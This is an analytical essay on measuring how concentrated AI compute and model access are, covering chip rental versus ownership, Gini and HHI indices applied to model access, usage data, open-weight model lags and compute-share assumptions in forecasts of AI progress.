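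Bitcoin mining power is the best comparison because it is also computing capacity. Miners run specialised machines that compete to add blocks to the ledger, and online markets let buyers direct other people's machines for a few hours at an agreed price. As with cloud computing, the machines age, unused hours cannot be saved for later, and the buyer never owns the hardware.

Renting also weakens any security estimate based on who owns the machines. Joseph Bonneau argued in *Why buy when you can rent?* (2016) that an attacker could rent a majority of the mining power for a short time. A short-term renter lacks the incentive that people often assume would stop a majority owner from damaging Bitcoin, which is that the owner's machines would lose value. The Nakamoto coefficient for owners of mining machines could therefore be high while one renter briefly controls more than half of the power.

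AI compute is harder to assemble this way. Mining machines work independently and exchange very little data, so a buyer can combine thousands of small lots from different sellers. Training a large model requires fast connections between chips, and even SpaceX struggled to combine Colossus 1 with its other sites. Holding a majority of mining power for a few hours can also be enough to reverse a payment. The advantage from AI compute has no sharp threshold at half of the total, and a developer with most of the world's AI chips for an afternoon could not do much with them.

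### When ownership affects access

Who owns the chips might not matter if developers can rent whatever they need. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models when ownership does matter. Song is the sole author and used AI tools extensively, and all the paper's numbers come from simulations.

People in the model buy three things: a good that AI makes cheaply, a good in fixed supply such as well-located land, and everything else. "Access" means a person's share of the fixed good. With δ as the weight that people give the fixed good relative to everything else,

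access share = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of the fixed good owned.

Owning compute increases a person's access only by adding to their purchasing power, through the rent the compute earns above its running cost. Let R be the total compute rent, and let Z be everyone's combined purchasing power after buying the AI-made good but before receiving any income from the fixed good. Each additional percentage point of compute ownership then raises a person's access share by (1 − δ)R/Z percentage points.

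Song compares two ways compute might limit production. In the first, chips are an ordinary input, demand for the AI-made good is fixed and technology keeps improving. Each chip does more, so an extra one becomes almost worthless. Total rent falls from 64.28 to nearly zero, and so does the effect of owning compute on access. In the second, a hard limit keeps output below what people want to buy. Rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53, and each extra point of compute ownership adds 0.30 points of access.

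In this model, concentrated chip ownership leads to unequal access only while capacity is scarce enough to earn lasting rents. The 30% rise in rental prices, the extra cost of short-term compute and SpaceX's confidence that it could find other tenants suggest that capacity was scarce in 2026. They don't show that the scarcity will last, since rental prices fell between 2023 and 2024.

Making ownership more equal can make access less equal. Suppose δ is one half, and one person has 75% of the purchasing power and 25% of the fixed good, while another has the reverse. Each has a 50% share of access. Dividing the fixed good equally changes their shares to 62.5% and 37.5%, because the person with less purchasing power no longer has a larger share of the fixed good to make up for it. In Song's simulation of 200 people, dividing land equally raises the Gini coefficient for access from 0 to 0.117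 when the people with the most purchasing power own the least land, but lowers it from 0.235 to 0.117 when they own the most.

The model assumes competitive markets in which anyone can rent at the going price. Song acknowledges that control can matter beyond the income it brings. Even if compute earned no rent, SpaceX could recall Colossus 1, and a tenant with no other supplier would lose access.

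### Separate indices for owners, contract holders and controllers

A study can account for renting by listing owners, contract holders and controllers separately and calculating each index for all three lists. A contract holder has the right to run work on the chips. The controller list needs to specify a time period. For example, Anthropic's contract for SpaceX chips can be ended on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic counts as their controller for the next month but not for the next year.

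The table applies this to the chips the five developers were using at the end of 2025, with Colossus 1 already rented out. It assumes that long contracts prevent cloud companies from taking back their other chips within a year.

| List | Who gets Colossus 1 | Who gets the other chips OpenAI and Anthropic rent | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | SpaceX | Cloud companies, outside the list | 0.54 | 0.39 |
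| Contract holder | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| Controller for the next month | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.225 | 0.236 |
| Controller a year from now | SpaceX | OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.186 | 0.222 |

The owner row leaves out the chips that Google and Meta use for other purposes, so its Gini coefficient is 0.54 instead of 0.63. If cloud companies were able and willing to switch off their tenants at any time, the controller rows would match the owner row. A fuller version would add Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave to the owners. It would also add them to the controllers wherever their contracts let them reclaim chips within the chosen time.

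## Who can use frontier models

Most people and businesses that use AI use a finished model through an app or an API (an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model) and never rent chips. The developer decides who may use which model, and how much. This access is harder to plot on a Lorenz curve than chips are because it has no fixed total to divide. When Anthropic lets one more company use Claude, no other company loses access. But the chips that run the model are limited, so developers ration use with prices and usage limits.

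*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides unequal access into three dimensions: availability, quality and quantity. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user, but the division works for models too.

Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. A company must offer the agent, the law must allow it, and the necessary infrastructure must exist. The user must also be able to afford the agent, understand its language and know how to operate it. Quality covers reasoning, speed, reliability and the outside tools an agent can use. Quantity is how many agents a user can run.

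Of availability, quality and quantity, only quantity can be added up the way chips can. Availability is often yes or no, and quality is usually a test score. Quantity can also partly replace quality, because several weaker agents sometimes outperform one better agent, although the benefit of adding more falls quickly if the agents are all alike.

### Fifty organisations out of 10,000

Suppose a developer gives 50 of 10,000 organisations access to a new model, and the 50 use it equally. The other 9,950 have no access, so the formula for added zeros gives a Gini coefficient of 9,950/10,000, or 0.995. The table changes one assumption at a time.

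| Who uses the model | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 10,000, equally | 0.995 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 50 of 10,000, one of which accounts for half the use | 0.997 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 100 of 10,000, equally | 0.990 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 of 10,000, the developer itself | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 of 200, equally | 0.75 | 0.02 | 50 |

The Gini coefficient is almost the same for a model with 100 users as for one that only its developer can use, but the HHI is 100 times as high for the second. The first and last rows have the same 50 users, but the last has fewer organisations that might have been admitted.

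Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. The Gini coefficient for access to the model is near 1 if the population is every company that writes software, but much lower if it is only the few hundred organisations whose software everyone else relies on.

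A coefficient of 0.995 also doesn't show who the 50 are or what they do with the model. If one of them uses it to fix a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses the browser benefits, but the coefficient stays the same. Giving a criminal gang access would lower the coefficient, even though the gang might use the model to do harm.

The Gini coefficient of 0.995 also doesn't reflect what the excluded organisations use instead. If they have an older model worth 90% as much to them as a frontier model, the Gini coefficient for the value of the best model each organisation can use is 0.0006.

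That figure is too reassuring if users compete. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones. A 10% gap in quality could then decide who gets the better price nearly every time. The paper leaves open whether this is worse than existing inequalities, since agents could also help people against online platforms that now have great power over them.

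### Choosing a unit

The organisation that ranks highest can change with the unit of measurement. In this made-up example, the bank pays $30 per million text tokens for a restricted model, while the start-up and the university pay $2 per million for a public one. The museum could use the public model but doesn't.

| Unit | Bank | Start-up | University | Museum | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use public models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
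| Permission to use the restricted model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Text tokens a month, billions | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Spending a month, $ thousand | 30 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Months behind the best model | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | not a share |

Text tokens measure quantity most directly, but they aren't a standard unit. Irwin and colleagues point out that the token count for the same sentence depends on the language and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 40 in another language, speakers of the other language pay twice as much for the same thing, but their token count makes it look as if they use twice as much AI.

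The count also depends heavily on the task. In *Economic Index* data from spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many text tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. If two people had identical subscriptions and one built an app while the other asked for an explanation, the Gini coefficient of their token use would be about 0.44, where the maximum for two people is 0.5.

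Measuring access by spending gives more weight to expensive models, which are usually better, but price does not always reflect quality. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $2 per million input text tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 55 on one widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. A company that switched from Opus to Kimi without changing its workload would cut its spending by about half, and a measure based on spending would record a large loss of access.

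A Gini coefficient of model test scores is close to meaningless because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If one user's best model scores 368 and another's scores 337, the coefficient is 0.022. Subtracting 300 from both scores leaves the gap between the models the same but raises the coefficient to 0.148. Chips and dollars don't have this problem, because a value of zero means that someone has none.

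Sharp and colleagues suggest separate indicators, such as the share of people using agents at each income level, the gap in test scores between free and premium agents, and how agents of different quality perform against each other in controlled contests. These indicators can't be added up into one number, but each has a clear meaning.

### Use across countries and states

Anthropic publishes Lorenz curves for the use of its models. Its Economic Index is a series of reports based on samples of Claude conversations. For each country or US state, it computes a usage index by dividing the place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A value of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

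Countries rank very differently by total use than by use per person. The United States had 21.6% of global use in Anthropic's first figures to include geography. India was second, with 5.8% in November 2025, according to Anthropic's brief on India. But India's per-person usage index was 0.27 in Anthropic's September 2025 report, compared with 4.6 for Singapore and 0.2 for Nigeria.

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Gini coefficient of the usage index across US states fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. This coefficient weights all states equally, regardless of population, so it doesn't measure inequality among US residents. For example, if a state with 9 million people uses 1 unit per person and a state with 1 million people uses 4, the coefficient is 0.30 when the states are weighted equally and 0.21 when they are weighted by population. Neither version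 includes inequality among people in the same state.

The fall of 0.05 covered only three months, which was too short a period to support a forecast. At that pace, states would have reached equality in about two years. Anthropic estimated two to five years, using a model in which each state's index moves towards 1 by a constant proportion every quarter. Using data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lengthened the range to five to nine years in *Learning curves* because convergence had slowed.

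Across countries, however, use became less equal. The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%, and the Gini coefficient across countries rose. Because the group has a fixed size, an influx of new countries with little use can't explain the increase in its share.

These figures cover only one company's products. A country where most people prefer ChatGPT would have a low usage index for Claude even if its residents used AI heavily.

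### Use across customers

Sales figures suggest much more inequality among customers than among states. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers paid the other 26%.

These figures set a lower bound on the Gini coefficient. If all customers within each group spent the same amount, the coefficient would be the large customers' share of revenue minus their share of the population, or 0.74 − 0.0003 ≈ 0.74. Any inequality within the groups raises it. The large customers spent an average of $2.2 million and the small ones about $230, close to the price of a year of a $20-a-month subscription.

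*Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of the company's revenue in 2025. US accounting rules require companies to disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more, so each of the others presumably supplied less than that. The HHI of customer revenue was therefore between 0.03 and about 0.10, the same as if revenue were split equally among 10 to 35 customers.

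Some investors guess that the two customers are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to 程. Both are coding tools that let programmers choose among several companies' models. If the guess is right, each customer represents many users, as a cryptocurrency exchange does, so counting each as one overstates concentration among programmers. But counting them this way gives a fair idea of the two customers' bargaining power with Anthropic.

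### No access or no interest

Low use does not always mean exclusion. Sharp and colleagues note that some people and organisations choose not to use agents for ethical or practical reasons. Someone who tries a chatbot once is not necessarily excluded either, just as Buterin points out that people who hold a few dollars of cryptocurrency for fun are not necessarily poor.

Claude use per person varies between US states, with a Gini coefficient of 0.32. Differences in permission can't explain this, because Anthropic offers Claude on the same terms in every state. Anthropic found that the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation between states. Each 1% increase in that share is associated with 0.36% more use per person.

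The evidence for countries is more ambiguous. Claude use per person rises with GDP per person, which fits several explanations. A $20 subscription takes a much larger share of a typical income in Nigeria than in Singapore, but Nigeria also has fewer of the office jobs in which people use Claude. The explanation for China is simpler, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

Limits on quantity are harder to detect because they change people's behaviour before anyone reaches them. In February 2026, every paying Claude.ai user could choose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, but Opus accounted for only 51% of their use. It handled 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that some people pick a cheaper model because it is good enough for an easy task, and others because they want to avoid usage limits. Both choices look the same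 in usage data, although only the second group has less access than it wants.

As with chips, waiting lists and prices can help separate the two, as can rejected applications and the number of users who reach their limits. If use by small firms jumps after the price of a model halves, the old price was probably keeping them out.

People with equal access can still get different results. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher in their conversations than newer users. The gap was still about 4 points when Anthropic compared similar tasks, models and countries. Practice may have made the longer-term users better at using Claude, but people who got poor results may also have given up before six months.

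### Delayed releases and lost access

Developers don't always give everyone access to a model on the same day. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 4 November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot took an unusual step between the two releases. It measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced it. Anyone who downloaded the weights therefore had their own copy of the model, but with this ability weakened.

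A model that a developer uses only internally doesn't appear in customer data. The developer's staff may be using it to write code or design the next model, but indices calculated from customer data won't change. To include such models, an analyst would have to add developers to the population and find out which models they use internally.

Hosted access can end, much as a compute lease can. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf makes coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. It had to look for capacity from other companies that sold access to Claude, though its customers could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

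About two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use the models for benchmarking and safety tests. Both companies had partial access, so a list that recorded each as a 1 or a 0 would have been wrong.

Removing one customer from a list of millions changes none of the indices noticeably, but the harm to that customer depends on what alternatives they have. A programmer whose tool offers models from three developers can switch in a minute. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer other resources to rely more heavily on agents, so an interruption would hurt them more than an index of past use suggests.

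### Open weights

A downloaded copy of a model's weights is the closest thing in AI to a token in a private wallet, because the developer can't take it back, change it or see how it is used. Unlike a token, it can be copied, so any number of organisations can each have the whole model.

Organisations still need compute to run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the "3T class", meaning roughly 3 trillion parameters, and Maier puts its predecessor, which has the same base, at 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters fill the memory of 35 H100s, leaving no room for users' requests. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each costs $613,000 a year, which would buy about 61 billion text tokens of output from Moonshot. Using half a byte per parameter would roughly halve the number of chips, but most small organisations would still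 find hosted access cheaper.

The Gini coefficient for permission to download an open-weight model is correctly 0, but it doesn't measure how good the model is. An alternative is to measure how far in time the model trails the best proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a capability index and finds the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched it.

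| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, or about three months. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it is always smallest at release. If a new model came out every 90 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag over time would be 64 + 45, or 109 days.

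The lag also depends on which open-weight models a user can use. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, so the lag is about six months for a government agency that can't use Chinese models.

Other tests give longer lags. On Epoch AI's own capabilities index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to the public tests. For users with unusual tasks, the lag is probably closer to eight to ten months.

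Unlike shares, a lag in months doesn't depend on how many non-users the analyst includes or where the zero point of the test scale is set. It also roughly indicates how long an exclusive advantage lasts. If 50 of 10,000 organisations have a restricted model and open-weight models reach the same level three months later, the other 9,950 are excluded from that level of capability for only three months, provided they can pay for the compute.

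But the calculation covers only models that the public can use, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1. If Anthropic's staff had Fable 5.1 two months before its release, Kimi was about five months behind them in December, not three. Delaying a release can also shorten the published lag. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.1 by another 30 days, and no other public model had reached its score first, Kimi would have been 34 days behind at release instead of 64, without being any better.

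## Concentration figures in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters estimate how many chips a developer will have by multiplying its share of the world's compute by the world total, then estimate what models it could build with them. The share can change quickly, and the number of chips is only a rough guide to the models' capability.

### How long two developers can outgrow the world

In May 2026, Epoch AI worked through what it called a naive illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. After t years,

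share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ.

If the share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8 years. Starting from 18%, which the end-2025 estimates imply, delays this by about four months. If the combined share of all five frontier developers grew at the same rate from 38%, it would reach 80% in 2.6 years.

This growth first hits a limit in the market for new chips. If the world's total compute is 1 and the two developers have a share s, they need 3s of new compute in the next year, and the industry adds 2. They must therefore take a fraction of the new compute equal to 1.5 times their current share of the total. That is 30% in the first year, 40% in the second and 95% in the fifth. In the sixth it would be 126%, which is possible only if they also take over chips that others already use, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

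From then on, the two could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop progress, because chips would still improve and developers could train new models on existing ones.

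### Newer growth rates

The result depends on the ratio of the two growth rates, and estimates of both have changed. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes a surge in 2023. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. The total's latest annual growth, 2.6-fold, is already close. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

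The newest growth rates for the two developers are for compute spending, which Josh You says is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If their compute grew at those rates from the end of 2025, their combined total would grow about 3.4-fold in the first year.

| Growth of the two developers | World growth | Years for share to double | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
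| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 3.3× | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.4× | 2.6× | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 |

The fourth row uses the latest figure for each rate and gives a result close to Epoch AI's illustration, because both rates are lower. But spending is an imperfect measure of compute, because higher rental prices in 2026 reduced how much compute each dollar bought, while newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

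Revenue has grown fast enough to pay for much of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026.

Capacity estimates also fit the illustration so far. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with less, and that both would end the year above 5. He estimated that the two companies would take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027, while the illustration requires 30% and 40%. His figures may not be independent support, because Epoch AI's article already cited outside forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts for each company.

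The trend becomes much harder to sustain in 2028. The podcast's host suggested that each company might keep tripling its power, from 2 gigawatts to 6 in 2026, 18 in 2027 and 54 in 2028. Patel expects the world to add roughly 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts in those years. Tripling would take a combined 27% of the new capacity in 2026, 48% in 2027 and 103% in 2028.

Patel doubts that the two will reach even 100 gigawatts by then. Google, Meta and Amazon may not want to sell that much compute, and he thinks prices would have to rise from $10–15 million per megawatt to $25–50 million. Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt, so it can outbid most rivals, but it could lose that advantage if regulation or safety concerns kept its best models off the market.

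The two could hold a majority of the world's compute without tripling their share. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year and they take 30% of new compute in 2026 and 45% in 2027, they will have about 38% of the total at the end of 2027. To pass half by the end of 2028, they would need at least 58% of that year's new compute.

### Why forecasters use a share

Multiplying a share by the world total gives a number of chips, but a Gini coefficient can't be converted this way because it doesn't determine the size of any one holder's share. Buterin describes two dystopias, each with 1,000 people and a Gini coefficient of about 0.5. The largest holder has 0.2% of the total in one and 50% in the other. If developers divided 16 million H100e in those proportions, the largest would have 32,000 in the first case and 8 million in the second.

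The HHI is slightly more informative because the largest share must lie between the HHI and its square root. An HHI of 0.09 therefore puts the largest share between 9% and 30%, which is still too wide a range for most forecasts.

### Compute shares in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the scenario, projects that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. It also projects that the leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold a year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027, so that company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

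The share directly determines the size of the training runs in the scenario:

training compute = world total × company's share × fraction used for training × operations per chip.

For a model trained between July 2025 and February 2026, Dean assumed that the world had 18 million H100e and that the company held 9% of them and used 40% of its compute for training, which comes to 648,000 H100e. If each performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at 30% utilisation, eight months of training takes about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which matches Dean's figure. Halving the company's assumed share would halve the estimated training compute.

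Dean used companies' shares of the compute in use rather than their shares of ownership. Taking OpenAI as the leader for illustration, he projected that it would use 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 but own about 6%. Putting the ownership share into the formula would make the training run less than a third as large. Ownership matters in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Dean's work and argues that other countries will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute.

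The projected share was about right for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 11% of the compute running at the end of that year, or 9% of all the compute sold. The projected training runs were less accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, but that probably no company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It called its uncertainty extremely wide. It also found the race closer than in the scenario, with a lead of 0–2 months among the top American companies instead of 3–9.

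The group then expected training compute to grow more slowly than before, which would delay the scenario's later stages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the group averaged by category to limit compute's influence on the overall grade. It did this because most of its uncertainty is about what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce. A later revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up researchers' work, and its forecast dates were slightly earlier.

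### From compute to capability

Anthropic has since released information that further weakens the link between a company's total compute and its training runs. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress and that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes training after pretraining. A reply there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

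At 30% utilisation, 43,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is less than 4% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and about 0.3% of the world total. All five frontier developers could have spared that many chips, so differences in their shares didn't determine which of them could do a run of this size. They may not all have been able to get the same results from it.

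Kaplan's claim about algorithms is easy to misread, because better algorithms may explain most of the improvement from one year to the next but little of the difference between companies in the same year. If everyone learns the same techniques, all developers improve and the one with the most compute keeps its advantage. Compute shares are misleading when algorithms differ between companies. Suppose developer A has 20% of the world's compute and B has 10%, but B gets three times as much from each operation. If both use the same fraction of their compute for training, B can train as if it had 1.5 times A's compute.

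There is some evidence for such differences. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic can't check this because it doesn't have its competitors' data.

Even shared algorithms can benefit the largest developers most. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in one of 10²⁵. A small developer that copied it would gain much less than a large one. The difference would be smaller between frontier developers, whose training runs are closer in size.

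The overestimates of training compute suggest that forecasters overestimated the share of Anthropic's chips that goes into a single model. They don't show that Epoch AI overestimated how many chips Anthropic has, because that figure comes mainly from electrical power. Anyone who used the inflated training compute figures to measure the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms would have underestimated it, because the same capability would seem to have taken more compute.

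Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports using shares to predict the pace of research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, including ideas for using fewer chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

In this model, doubling R&D compute with the same labour raises the rate of progress by 37%. OpenAI used 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. If both devoted the same fraction of their compute to R&D and had equal labour, OpenAI would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. A larger share of compute would therefore speed up progress, but less than proportionally.

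Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that accounting for growth in R&D compute brings that share below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

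A developer's share of total compute is only a proxy for its share of R&D compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute. If several did so, forecasters could use shares of R&D compute directly.

### A forecast question that can be settled

"Will AI compute become more concentrated?" has no definite answer, because the indices can move in opposite directions. The following question does:

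> On 31 December 2027, will OpenAI and Anthropic together use at least 30% of the world's operating AI compute, measured in H100e? The population is all users worldwide. Chips count if either company owns or rents them for research, training or inference. Compute for models served by a cloud company counts only if the developer pays for it. The share is the sum of the two companies' medians in Epoch AI's AI Chip Users data, divided by the median for all compute sold up to 30 September 2027 in its AI Chip Sales data. The September cutoff allows one quarter for installation. The question will be resolved using the versions online on 1 July 2028, and is void if either figure is missing.

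The two companies used 2.93 million of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, or 18.3%. Two years of growth at Epoch AI's illustrative rates would raise this share to 32.6%, so the answer would be yes. The table changes one clause of the question at a time and keeps the same growth rates.

| Clause | Projected share | At least 30%? |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 32.6% | Yes |
| End of 2026 instead of 2027 | 24.4% | No |
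| All chips sold, with no allowance for installation | 26.1% | No |
| Two quarters for installation | 43.5% | Yes |
| All OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud included | About 37% | Yes |
| Low ends of both 90% intervals instead of medians | 23.3% | No |
| Chips owned instead of used | Probably far below 30% | No |

The Microsoft row adds 25% to OpenAI's compute, roughly Epoch AI's central guess. Epoch AI's upper bound of 50% gives a projected share of about 42%.

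The low-end row is stricter than requiring 95% confidence in the combined total, unless the errors in the two estimates are perfectly correlated. A better way to include uncertainty would be to ask Epoch AI what fraction of its simulations give a combined share of at least 30%. The simulations would have to draw the developers' compute and the world total together, because some of the same uncertainties affect both.

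The growth rates matter as much as the wording. Under the original wording, the two companies' share will be only 24.4% if they grow threefold a year and the world grows 2.6-fold, but 43.4% if they grow fourfold.

The question also needs a rule for new kinds of chips. Epoch AI's sales data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but OpenAI is starting to deploy its own chips. If the user data include these chips but the sales data don't, the share will be too high. The simplest rule is to leave out any chip that doesn't appear in both datasets.
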